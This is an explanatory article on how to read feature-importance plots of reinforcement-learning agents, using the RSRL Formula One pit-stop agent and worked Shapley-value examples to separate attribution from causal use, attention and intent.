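# Feature-importance plots of learned agents: what they show about attention, causal use and intent

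## A racing agent and the claim drawn from its plot

A feature-importance plot is a bar chart that ranks a trained model's inputs, called features, by how much each contributes to one of the model's outputs. The length of a feature's bar shows its attribution, the share of that output which the plotting method assigns to it. Engineers draw these plots because modern models are usually neural networks, and people can't simply read the reasons for a result from a network's long chain of arithmetic. Some of these models are agents, which observe a situation and repeatedly choose actions in it. People who see an agent's importance plot tend to take the tallest bar as what the agent is looking at, and then as what it is trying to do.

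In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy*, Thomas, Russo and colleagues (2025) introduced RSRL (Race Strategy Reinforcement Learning), an agent that picks the tyre changes for one car in a simulated Formula One race. The researchers came from Imperial College London and the Mercedes team, and they used Mercedes' own simulator.

### What the agent does

Once a race starts, a team can't alter the car, but it can change the tyres. Soft tyres are fast but wear out quickly, hard tyres are slower but last longer, and medium tyres are in between. A pit stop loses time at first, but fresh tyres recover it over the following laps. In a dry race, each driver must use at least two of these compounds (Méndez and Thraves, 2026, *AI-Assisted Decision Support for Formula 1 Pit-Stop Strategy*), so everyone has to stop at least once and the main decision is when. If an accident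 brings out the safety car, the whole field slows and a stop loses less time than usual. The best time to stop also depends on when rivals stop, because overtaking is difficult and a car stuck behind another loses time. Some later racing agents, such as those that Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) trained against one another in *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, adapt their stops to what competitors do.

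Once a lap, RSRL chooses one of four actions: stay out, or pit for soft, medium or hard tyres. It bases the choice on fourteen inputs, called state features. Three describe the race, namely the track, the share of the race completed and the safety car's status. Eight describe the car, namely its position, its current compound, the time it loses per lap to tyre wear, its last lap time relative to a reference lap, whether each of the three compounds is still available, and whether it could legally finish as things stand. The last three are the gaps in seconds to the car ahead, the car behind and the leader. "Ahead" means ahead in the race order, so the car physically in front on the track may be a different one, such as a backmarker about to be lapped. None of the inputs describes the tyres on other cars.

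An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. RSRL's policy was not written by hand but learned through reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that later actions earn more reward. By the definition in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent".

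RSRL's reward depends almost entirely on where the car finishes. The agent gets 1 for each ordinary lap, and the first stop that satisfies the two-compound rule counts as ordinary. Each further stop subtracts 10. The agent loses 1,000 for a failure such as calling for tyres the car doesn't have or finishing on a single compound. At the end of the race it receives 100 times the championship points for its place, which is 2,500 for a win, 1,000 for fifth, 800 for sixth, 100 for tenth and nothing below that. The test race, the Bahrain Grand Prix, has 57 laps, so ordinary laps can add at most 57 to the reward, less than the 200 difference between fifth and sixth. Thomas and colleagues left out intermediate rewards because, they argue, nobody can tell midway through a race whether a decision was good. The reward does not include the gap to the car ahead.

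This leaves the agent on lap 10 with the reward that matters some 47 laps away. RSRL accounts for this delay with action values, or Q-values. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) formally defines the Q-function as the reward expected from now until the end if the agent takes a particular action at this step and follows its policy from then on. In training, RSRL also discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per lap, so from lap 10 a fifth place counts for roughly 620 instead of 1,000.

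The agent takes whichever of the four actions has the highest value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network outputs 660 for staying out and 640, 635 and 600 for the three kinds of stop. The car then stays out, and saying that RSRL "decided" not to pit means only that staying out had the highest value.

A strategist would want to know whether the car is catching the one ahead or dropping back, but one lap's features don't show this. Thomas and colleagues therefore used a recurrent neural network, which combines each lap's inputs with a running summary of earlier laps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as the general pattern for agents, in which each observation updates an internal state and the policy works from that state. So in RSRL, the same four-second gap can lead to different action values, depending on the earlier laps.

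### How well it races

The simulated car had the pace for an average finish of about P5.5, halfway between fifth and sixth place. With RSRL choosing its tyre strategy, it averaged P5.33 over 1,920 simulations. A baseline that picked at random among the strategies on the Formula One website for that race averaged P5.63, and Mercedes' own strategy model, which uses probabilities and rules of thumb, averaged P5.86. These differences are small, but Thomas and colleagues point out that the car's pace and the simulator's randomness limit what any strategy can achieve. The P5.33 is for the best version they found in testing, so it probably overstates the agent's performance a little. Still, the input plot describes an agent that is competent at this race.

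Other tracks were another matter. Thomas and colleagues trained three further versions on one, two and nine tracks, then ran each about 900 times per track on fourteen tracks. The table compares their average finishing places with those of Mercedes' model. (The running text of the paper swaps the figures for the one-track and two-track versions; these follow its table of results.)

| Version | Training tracks | On its training tracks | On unseen tracks |
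|---|---|---|---|
| RSRL-1 | Japan | 1.77 places ahead | 4.01 places behind |
| RSRL-2 | Japan and Bahrain | 0.93 places ahead | 6.40 places behind |
| RSRL-9 | Nine tracks | 0.87 places behind | 0.21 places ahead |

Some of the failures look bizarre. In Abu Dhabi, the Japan-only version typically ran on medium tyres until about lap 38, changed to softs, and then stopped for more softs on laps 41 and 42. It finished 8.5 places behind Mercedes' model on average. In Mexico, the two-track version stopped on lap 3 and again on laps 44 and 46, and did even worse. Training on more tracks fixed most of these failures but made performance somewhat worse on the familiar tracks.

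All three networks are separate from the Bahrain specialist that averaged P5.33, and the importance plot covers only the specialist. The comparison still matters for reading the plot because agents with the same inputs, reward and design learned very different policies. Knowing what the designers rewarded therefore isn't enough to work out what a particular network learned to do with the gap to the car ahead.

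### The plot for lap 10

Thomas and colleagues illustrated their explanations with a single decision, RSRL's choice to stay out on lap 10 of the simulated 2023 Bahrain Grand Prix. They produced the importance plot with TimeSHAP, a method for models that process sequences. TimeSHAP builds on Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs that led to it. The researchers gave an average error figure as a check on the plot. They also explained the same decision with a decision tree that imitates the agent and with a calculation of the smallest change that would have led to a pit stop.

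The paper says RSRL is "looking towards the car ahead", based on the dominant bar for Gap Ahead. It says the agent is also "looking towards its expected pit window", the range of laps in which a stop is due. The evidence for this is the bar for Lap Number, since the lap number indicates when to pit.

The two sentences don't quite agree. Thomas and colleagues call Gap Ahead dominant, and then call Lap Number the most influential. If Lap Number ranks highest, Gap Ahead can be second at best, and "dominant" must mean something like "large". Lap Number is also missing from the list of fourteen inputs. It is presumably a more readable name for the share of the race completed, since the plot's labels replace the scaled versions of the features that the network receives, according to a note to the plot. Neither point is serious by itself, but the whole reading depends on which bars are tall and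 what they stand for.

The larger step is from the bars in the plot to the verb in the claim. Thomas and colleagues introduce the plot, along with the tree and the calculated change, as a way to highlight "the motivations behind the decisions" of RSRL. *Explainable Time Series Prediction of Tyre Energy in Formula One Race Strategy* (Todd, Winkler and Jiang, 2025), a sister paper from the same collaboration, uses feature importance on models that forecast the energy going into each tyre, and presents it as insight into "the reasoning behind the forecasts". *AI-driven race strategy could give Formula One teams competitive advantage* (2026), a King's College London news release on the follow-up study, reports that the explanations gave strategists the reasoning behind the models' decisions and encouraged confidence in them. It also reports that the models learned to undercut, which means to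 stop before the car ahead in order to pass it. This is an ordinary way to talk about such plots, and it comes easily because a human strategist on lap 10 would be watching the car in front and thinking about the pit window.

### Four claims in one sentence

"RSRL is looking towards the car ahead" runs together several claims that can be true or false separately. In order of increasing strength, for any feature with a tall bar, they are:

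1. This feature has the largest attribution for this output of the model.
2. The agent's action depends on this feature. If the feature changed and the other inputs stayed as they were, the action would change. That is what it means for the agent to make causal use of the feature.
3. The agent attends to this feature, or to the thing in the world that it measures. Call this the focus reading.
4. The agent has an aim concerning it, such as catching the car ahead. Call this the intent reading.

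Only the claim about attribution is in the plot. Each of the others needs a premise that the one before it doesn't supply.

Inferring dependence from attribution requires two assumptions. The first is that the output the method divided among the features determines the action, which is not guaranteed for RSRL because its action comes from comparing four outputs. The second is that the method's way of treating a feature as unknown is a good substitute for changing it. Both assumptions concern the method and the output its user applied it to, and knowledge of racing doesn't help with either.

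Dependence falls short of attention for a different reason. A driver's lap time depends on the weight of fuel in the car, whether or not the driver thinks about it. When people say that a strategist is attending to the car ahead, they usually mean that the strategist has singled it out and is keeping track of it. RSRL takes in all fourteen inputs on every lap, so the focus reading needs an account of what singling out would be in such a network, and a reason to think that a tall bar is a sign of it.

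Even if the agent attends to the car ahead, that doesn't show what it is aiming for. A strategist may watch the car ahead to catch it, to avoid coming out of the pits behind it, or to copy its stop, and the bar would be equally tall in each case. To choose between these aims, a reader needs a premise about which outcome the agent's actions would keep bringing about if circumstances changed. The textbook sense of "goal" doesn't supply that premise, because in that sense RSRL has the same goal on every lap of every race, the one in its reward. The intent reading is the more specific claim that on this lap the agent is after something to do with this car. The remark about the pit window has the same structure, with the share of the race completed in place of the gap and a future stop in place of the rival, but the word "expected" also implies that the agent is anticipating something.

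### Who needs to know which claim is true

An engineer maintaining such a system needs the claim about dependence to tell whether the advice will change if, say, the timing feed starts to report gaps two seconds too large. A true claim that the advice depends on Gap Ahead is enough for this, at least in the situation where it was established. The engineer can use a ranking of attributions instead only if the premise about the method holds.

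Whether RSRL is trying to catch the car ahead matters more to the strategist on the pit wall. Suppose she hears over the radio that the car has an engine problem and will soon retire, which is not among RSRL's inputs. If RSRL's advice to stay out is part of an attempt to catch that car, she has good reason to ignore it. If the gap affects the action values for some other reason, the advice may still be sound. Méndez and Thraves write that a decision-support recommendation should help people judge when to follow, question or override it. Their own tool simulates the rest of the race under each available action and shows the strategist the spread of finishing positions, without any claim about what the agent is looking at.

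Other people have to decide whether to deploy an agent in a new setting, or check that it isn't pursuing something its designers never chose. They are asking directly about its aims, and they want an answer that holds outside the situations already tested. Someone who believed that the Japan-only version was trying to beat the car ahead would have expected at least a sensible attempt at it in Abu Dhabi, not two more stops within four laps of the first.

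Thomas and colleagues say their explanations are meant to improve users' trust. A strategist who trusts RSRL because it seems to look where she would look is relying on the focus reading, and probably on the intent reading too, even if she has seen only a bar chart.

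## What the height of a bar measures

The bars in RSRL's plot show estimated Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced these in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players when each player's contribution depends on who else is already taking part. For a model, the features are the players and the output is the payoff.

### Dividing a total

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members, where a vote needs a majority. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, and party C has 2. The parties join a coalition one at a time in random order, and the party whose arrival creates the majority gets the credit. This is always the second party to join. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit, even though C has only 2 seats.

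The general formula for player i is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

F is the set of all n players, and C is any group of them that leaves out i. The coalition value v(C) is what that group achieves by itself. The bracket is what i adds by joining the group. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what i adds across all orders of arrival. For a model, v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known.

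Four axioms single out this rule:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the output with every feature known minus the output with none known. Nothing is left over, and every bar is in the units of the output.
- Linearity: if an output is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For an agent, the bars for the difference between two action values are simply the differences between their bars.
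- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Splitting the total equally among all features would satisfy those three properties but still give credit to features that have no effect.

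*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the proof that only the Shapley value satisfies nullity, symmetry, efficiency and linearity. Any set of coalition values is a sum of pieces, each of which has a fixed value when all the features in some group are present and is zero otherwise. Nullity gives features outside the group no share of a piece, symmetry and efficiency divide it equally among the members, and linearity adds up each feature's shares across the pieces. So when an effect needs several features at once, the Shapley value divides it equally among them.

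The axioms hold for any coalition values, even nonsensical ones, so whether the bars mean anything depends on how those values were obtained.

### What stands in for a missing input

Unlike a parliament, which can vote without party C, a trained network can't run without one of its inputs. RSRL can't compute an output without some number for Gap Ahead, and its policy is defined only for complete observations. Whoever calculates the gap's importance therefore has to decide what the output "without the gap" means.

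The usual way to hide a feature from an agent is to replace its value with values from a background, which is either one reference input or a collection of them, and average the output over the substitutes. The alternative of training a new agent for every subset of the features would produce thousands of other agents, since RSRL's fourteen features have 16,384 subsets, and these agents might behave nothing like RSRL with a feature hidden. If a placeholder such as zero were used instead, the network would treat it as an ordinary gap in the middle of the range, because RSRL's scaled gaps run from −1 to 1 and the network was not trained to treat zero as "unknown".

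Beechey and colleagues use a self-driving car at a junction to show how much depends on this decision. A road sign gives the direction of the destination (right) and the distance (10 miles), and the car turns right. If the car would turn at random with the direction hidden, direction gets an attribution of 0.5 for the right turn and distance gets 0. If the car would instead turn right when it saw only "10 miles", each feature gets 0.25. With the whole sign visible, the car turns right in both cases, so watching it at this junction wouldn't show which attribution is correct.

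### A worked example

An invented model has two yes/no features. G is 1 when the gap to the car ahead is small and 0 when it is large. L is 1 late in the race and 0 early on. The output is 4G + 2L + 2GL, so a small gap adds 4, a late lap adds 2, and the combination adds another 2. The input to explain is G = L = 1, where the output is 8. In the background data, G and L are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

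There are four coalition values:

- With nothing known, the output averages 3.5.
- With only G = 1 known, L is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the output is 4 or 8 and averages 6.
- With only L = 1 known, the output is 2 or 8 and averages 5.
- With both known, it is 8.

If G arrives first, it adds 2.5, raising the value from 3.5 to 6, and L then adds 2. If L arrives first, it adds 1.5 and G then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.75 for G and 1.75 for L. These sum to 4.5, the difference between the value with both (8) and the value with neither (3.5), as the efficiency property requires.

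Now keep the model and the input as they are and change only the background.

| Background | Average output | Attribution of G | Attribution of L | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G and L each 0 or 1 with equal chance | 3.5 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 4.5 |
| Always a large gap, early in the race | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Always a small gap, early in the race | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Small gap 90% of the time, late lap half the time | 5.5 | 0.55 | 1.95 | 2.5 |

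The gap ranks first in the top two rows and last in the bottom two. If small gaps have probability p in the background and late laps have probability q, G's attribution is (1 − p)(5 + q). The more common small gaps are in the background, the shorter the bar, and if every background gap is small, the bar disappears. But the model responds to the gap in the same way in every row. On this late lap, widening the gap would cut the output from 8 to 2.

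Merrick and Taly (2019) conclude in *The Explanation Game* that an attribution explains a prediction relative to the chosen references. If the gap is small in this lap and in every reference lap, it can't help explain why this lap is different.

They also give a real example, a model that predicts whether Lending Club borrowers will default. One high-income applicant was rejected with a risk score of 0.28. When this applicant was compared with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When the comparison was only with accepted applicants, who averaged 0.05, those three contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first comparison would think that income and credit score had nothing to do with the rejection.

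More computing would not remove the differences that come from the choice of background. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the background as part of the quantity being estimated, so different backgrounds have different correct answers. But according to *RelShap* (2026), using the training set or the full dataset as the background makes a negligible difference, as long as the two have similar distributions. Problems arise when the background differs markedly from the training data.

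For a learned agent, it is harder to say what "the data that the model learned from" are. RSRL had no fixed dataset, because its own choices produced the races it trained on. It chose entirely at random at the start of training, and by the end it could be doing so as little as 0.5% of the time. A car that keeps making random pit stops drops far behind the field, so the gaps in early training races must have been very different from those in the finished agent's races. Thomas and colleagues don't state which background they used for the lap-10 plot.

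### From SHAP to TimeSHAP

The most widely used version of the method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It starts from a base value, the model's average output when no features are known, and assigns each feature a share of the difference between that value and the actual output (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). In the worked example, the base value of 3.5 and the shares of 2.75 and 1.75 add up to the output of 8.

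Lundberg and Lee define the coalition value as the expected output given the known features. Because that is hard to calculate, they offer two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the unknown features are independent of the known ones, which matters a good deal when features are correlated. If the model is also assumed to be linear, each unknown feature can simply be replaced with its average.

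The number of coalitions is another obstacle, since it doubles with every added feature. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a regression. It records the output for various coalitions, with the other features switched off, and fits a sum with one term per feature. Coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight. With fourteen features, a coalition of one has 924 times the weight of a coalition of seven. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the fitted terms are exactly the Shapley values if every coalition is included, so fitting only a sample of coalitions gives estimates.

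For a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between its current value and its average. So a tall bar can mean that the model responds strongly to the feature, that the feature's value is far from average, or both. *VARSHAP* (2025) raises a related problem with using SHAP to explain single predictions. SHAP usually replaces a feature's value with values drawn from the whole dataset, so two models that behave identically near the current input can get very different attributions because they differ far from it.

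An ordinary SHAP plot also leaves out a recurrent network's memory, such as RSRL's running summary of earlier laps. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) include its effect by altering the whole input sequence and running the network through it again. They decided against freezing the memory, which would give earlier inputs no credit, and against treating it as one extra feature, which would lump all earlier inputs together.

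TimeSHAP treats the input as a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each time step. It computes feature attributions by replacing whole rows with background values, and time-step attributions by replacing whole columns, using Kernel SHAP for both. Attributing importance to every single cell, such as the gap on lap 7, would involve far too many combinations, so TimeSHAP isolates only the cells where an important row meets an important column and groups the rest.

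Long sequences also have too many columns. TimeSHAP therefore looks for a point before which all the steps together contribute less than a small threshold, and merges those steps into one. In Bento and colleagues' tests, this cut the median sequence from about 139 steps to 14 and reduced the variation between repeated runs. The merging doesn't affect the feature bars. The budget of 32,000 coalitions used in those tests would have covered every coalition of fourteen features, so sampling needn't be a problem for a plot like RSRL's.

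The background in their paper is a single sequence in which every feature is set to its training-data average at every step. They applied the method to a bank's model for detecting account takeovers. The client's age had a high attribution, and a later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often. Two other features had bars of exactly zero. Bento and colleagues point out that a zero might mean the model ignores the feature, or might result from the choice of background. In this case, both features had the same value in every sequence.

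Thomas and colleagues describe TimeSHAP as giving the importance of features "of the current time step". But if they used its standard feature-level calculation, the lap 10 bar for Gap Ahead covers the gaps on all ten laps so far, and much of its height could come from lap 4. In the bank's model, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the score on average.

The other concerns Lap Number. Lap 10 of 57 is about 18% of the race. If the background was an average training lap, and most training races ran to the end, it was at around half distance. Switching off race progress would then have given the network ten laps in a row at half distance. Any sensible strategy depends on how much of the race is left, so the output would almost certainly change and the bar would be tall. Its height would then partly reflect how far lap 10 is from half distance, which is not evidence that the agent expects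 a stop.

### Other numbers that go by the name of importance

The simplest alternative to a Shapley value is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. If we treat G and L in the worked example as continuous, their gradients at G = L = 1 are 6 and 4. Gradients don't require a background, but they describe only how the output behaves near the current input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output isn't 0.

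Their own method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the input, as Shapley values do. In the worked example, with a large gap early in the race as the baseline, G gets 5 and L gets 3, the same as their Shapley values.

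The two methods sometimes give different results. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from 0 and 0 at the baseline to 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that is now 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues think preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". They had argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method with certain properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer other sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

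Permutation importance instead measures how much worse a model's predictions get when one feature is scrambled across a dataset, so that it no longer carries any information. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a model's reliance on a feature as its expected error with the feature scrambled, divided by its ordinary expected error. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the error doubles. Suppose the model in the worked example has a mean squared error of 1, all of it from random noise. Scrambling G raises the error to 14 and scrambling L raises it to 6, so the ratios are 14 and 6. If the noise had contributed an error of 10 instead of 1, the same model would have had ratios of only 2.3 and 1.5. Because permutation importance measures a feature's effect on accuracy over a whole dataset, it requires correct answers to compare the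 predictions with, and it can't explain a single decision such as staying out on lap 10.

### What a ranking leaves out

Hwang and colleagues point out that people mostly see attributions as a list of the features that mattered most. Making such a list usually means sorting by size and ignoring the sign. In the worked example with the original background, suppose the gap is large and the lap is late, so G = 0 and L = 1. The output is 2, and the attributions are −2.75 for G and 1.25 for L. Without its sign, G's bar is as tall as it was when the gap was small, although G now lowers the output. In discussing the lap-10 plot, Thomas and colleagues say that larger bars matter more, but they don't say whether the gap to the car ahead raised or lowered the value in question.

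Signs can also disappear earlier, when the method averages over the background. Merrick and Taly looked at a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a particular hour. The hour of the day had an attribution of only 3, so it looked nearly irrelevant. But when they compared the prediction with each background example separately, the hour had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the comparisons. Those attributions were often strongly positive or strongly negative, so they averaged out to nearly zero.

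The bars also don't show interactions between features. Suppose a second model has the output 5.5G + 3.5L − 1, in which the two features don't interact. At G = L = 1, with the original background, this model and the worked example both have an output of 8, an average of 3.5 and attributions of 2.75 and 1.75, so their plots are identical. But closing the gap always adds 5.5 to the second model's output, while in the worked example it adds 4 early in the race and 6 late in the race. A strategist therefore couldn't tell from the plot whether the gap matters more near the end. Sarpong and Commey describe extensions of the Shapley value, such as the Shapley–Taylor index, that have separate terms for joint effects but give the reader many more numbers to read.

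A local plot, like the one for lap 10, explains a single output, while a global plot summarises a collection of them. *φ-Table* (2025) describes the usual recipe for a global plot as averaging the absolute SHAP values over a sample and ranking the features by the result. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) likewise reports that people tend to add up local attributions to get a global picture. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative attributions from cancelling. In the worked example, the signed attributions of G and L both average zero over the four equally likely inputs. Their absolute values average 2.5 and 1.5 respectively, which gives a sensible ranking but no longer shows that a small gap raises the output and a large one lowers it.

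*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measured this loss on features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking down a network's internal activity. Scores for individual examples captured the direction of a feature's effect better than averaged scores did, even when only features active at the time were compared. They also seemed better at ranking features by importance, but that advantage disappeared among the active features.

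An average can overstate or understate how much a feature contributed in an individual case. The latest event contributed 41% of the bank model's score on average. In one account that Bento and colleagues examined, it contributed 0.36 of a score of 0.57. In another it contributed 0.001 of 0.84, because the fraud had already shown up in earlier events. So the lap-10 plot can't support a claim about what RSRL generally relies on, nor could a season's average support one about lap 10. A safety car might determine RSRL's decisions on the two or three laps when it is out and still have a short bar in the average.

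Feature-importance plots usually leave out the reference point too. Sarpong and Commey sum up its role as the answer to "Compared to what?", and readers can't answer that question from a bar chart that shows only feature names and bar lengths. Merrick and Taly think the person who wants the explanation should choose references that fit the question. If software gives an essay a B+, for example, they suggest comparing it with the essays that got an A− rather than with all the essays.

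A strategist who asks why RSRL stayed out on lap 10 presumably wants to know how that lap differed from the laps on which it pits, so those laps would be the natural background. Race progress would probably still have a tall bar, since most stops come later than lap 10. Gap Ahead's bar would depend on whether the gaps leading up to those stops differed from the gaps on the first ten laps, which the published plot doesn't show.

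## Whether the plot explains the action or a forecast

RSRL stays out on lap 10 because staying out has the highest of its four action values, each a forecast of future reward. A feature can raise or lower a forecast without changing the decision, so readers of an importance plot need to know whether the bars explain the forecast or the decision.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues separate three things about an agent that a plot could explain. Behaviour is what the agent does, expressed as the probability of an action. They measure the outcome by the return, which is the total future reward the agent collects on average. A prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by someone watching it.

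Each target has its own coalition value, because hiding a feature means something different in each case:

- Behaviour: $\mathbb{E}[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C]$. Take all the situations the agent meets in which the known features C have their current values, and average the probability of action a over them.
- Outcome: $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[G \mid s]$. Let the agent act on those averaged probabilities whenever it is in the situation s, and follow its normal policy everywhere else. The coalition value is the return G that this altered policy, μ, earns on average.
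- Prediction: $\mathbb{E}[\hat{v}(S) \mid S_C = s_C]$. Take the same situations as for behaviour, and average the estimated return $\hat{v}$ over them.

In the outcome calculation, hiding a feature changes what the agent does, and so changes the rest of the episode. In the prediction calculation, the agent acts as before and only the estimate becomes less precise. An outcome plot therefore requires running episodes as well as querying the network. For RSRL, someone would have to continue the race from lap 10 many times for every coalition of features, although *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) offers an approximation that needs less computation. RSRL's plot comes from TimeSHAP, which only queries the network, so it can't be an outcome plot.

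### The same sign, three sets of bars

The full version of the road-sign example adds a second junction after the right turn, where the sign points left and gives the distance as 2 miles. The car turns left there and arrives. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the destination, by a route of the same length. Turning right at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1.

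The car meets each of the two junctions once per trip, so they count equally in the averages. Either feature alone is enough to tell the junctions apart. This gives the following coalition values.

| Junction and target | Nothing known | One feature known | Both known | Attribution of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| First: return obtained | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
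| First: return predicted | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Second: return obtained | 4 | 9 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Second: return predicted | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the return, because both routes are equally long. Seeing the sign lowers the prediction, because it shows that the car is still at the far junction. At the second junction, a car that couldn't see the sign would leave the map half the time, so the sign contributes a lot to the outcome but only a little to the prediction.

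The prediction bars would look the same if the car steered only by the arrows and ignored the distances. The distance at the first junction would still have a prediction attribution of −0.25, because it would help an observer estimate the return.

Beechey and colleagues' Tic-Tac-Toe example shows the opposite. Their agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the expected return is zero from every position. In the position they examine, the agent loses unless it takes the bottom-centre square. The outcome plot gives the highest attributions to the opponent's two squares, which create the threat. The prediction plot gives all nine squares exactly zero, because the forecast never varies. Someone who saw only the prediction plot would wrongly conclude that nothing on the board mattered to this move.

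The sign of a bar can also differ between targets. In their version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the secret is two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. This clue narrows the code to AB or BA, so it has a large positive attribution for the agent's next guess and for the return. Its attribution for the prediction is large and negative, because a clue of zero would have been better, leaving BB as the only possibility.

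A plot of one target can still suggest a hypothesis about another. In Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues found that some unopened squares with mines under them had negative attributions for the return. A natural guess is that seeing those squares unopened makes the agent more likely to open them. They checked by computing the behaviour attributions, which supported the guess, but they stress that the first plot hadn't guaranteed it.

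### A tall bar with no effect on the choice

For an agent like RSRL, the trouble is easiest to see with two invented action values. Let g be the gap to the car ahead in seconds:

$$\text{stay out} = 1000 - 50g$$

$$\text{pit} = 1000 - 50g + 10(\text{lap} - 15)$$

The gap is now 2 seconds and it is lap 10. The background is a gap of 8 seconds on lap 20.

| Output | At the background | Now | Attribution of gap | Attribution of lap |
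|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of staying out | 600 | 900 | +300 | 0 |
| Value of pitting | 650 | 850 | +300 | −100 |
| Pitting minus staying out | +50 | −50 | 0 | −100 |

The agent stays out because the value of staying out, 900, is higher than the value of pitting, 850. The gap has the only bar in the plot for staying out, and in the plot for pitting its bar is three times as tall as the lap's. But a change in the gap moves both values by the same amount, so the agent would stay out on lap 10 whether the gap was 1 second or 15. Only the lap affects the choice, and it has no bar in the plot for the action the agent took.

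These attributions are correct, since a small gap does make this agent's forecast better by 300. But a reader would be wrong to treat a bar that explains the forecast as a reason for the agent's choice.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) found the same thing in chess. In one position, the chess engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every white move by roughly the same amount. As a result, two earlier methods for drawing saliency maps (heat maps of the input) marked White's queen as important to the bishop move.

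Another example, from a racing game, separates the two kinds of importance within one network. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent for Atari games whose network splits into two branches. One branch estimates how good the current situation is. The other estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the situation's overall value. The network combines the two estimates to get the value of each action. Because the situation's value is the same for every action, the agent can choose an action using the advantage branch alone.

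In the driving game Enduro, Wang and colleagues mapped the pixels to which each branch was most sensitive. The value branch was most sensitive to the score display and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage branch was largely insensitive to the picture while the road was clear, but sensitive to the car immediately in front when there was one. The score, for example, could help a forecast but be of no use for steering.

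These maps illustrate the distinction but are weak evidence about the agent. Wang and colleagues show two moments of play, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists their summary among the saliency-map claims it reviews. The split between the branches also isn't unique, because adding a constant to the situation's value and subtracting it from every advantage leaves the action values unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore had to fix the split by a convention, subtracting the average advantage. The difference between two action values doesn't depend on this convention, because anything the two share cancels.

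### What RSRL's plot probably explains

Thomas and colleagues never state which output they gave to TimeSHAP, but the best clue is their check on the plot's fidelity. They report a mean absolute error of 124.39 over 100 time steps in 10 simulations, which they put at 5% of the maximum reward of 2,500. From this they conclude that the importance values are "accurate and consistent with the actual rewards". This comparison makes sense only if the output is in units of reward, so the plot most likely explains an action value, presumably the value of staying out.

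They also don't state which quantities they compared, and there are two plausible readings. They may have added up the bars and the base value and compared the total with the network's output. Exact Shapley values always pass that test because the efficiency axiom guarantees the total, but any other division of the same total passes too. In the invented example, a plot that gave the lap all 300 points for staying out and the gap none would have an error of zero.

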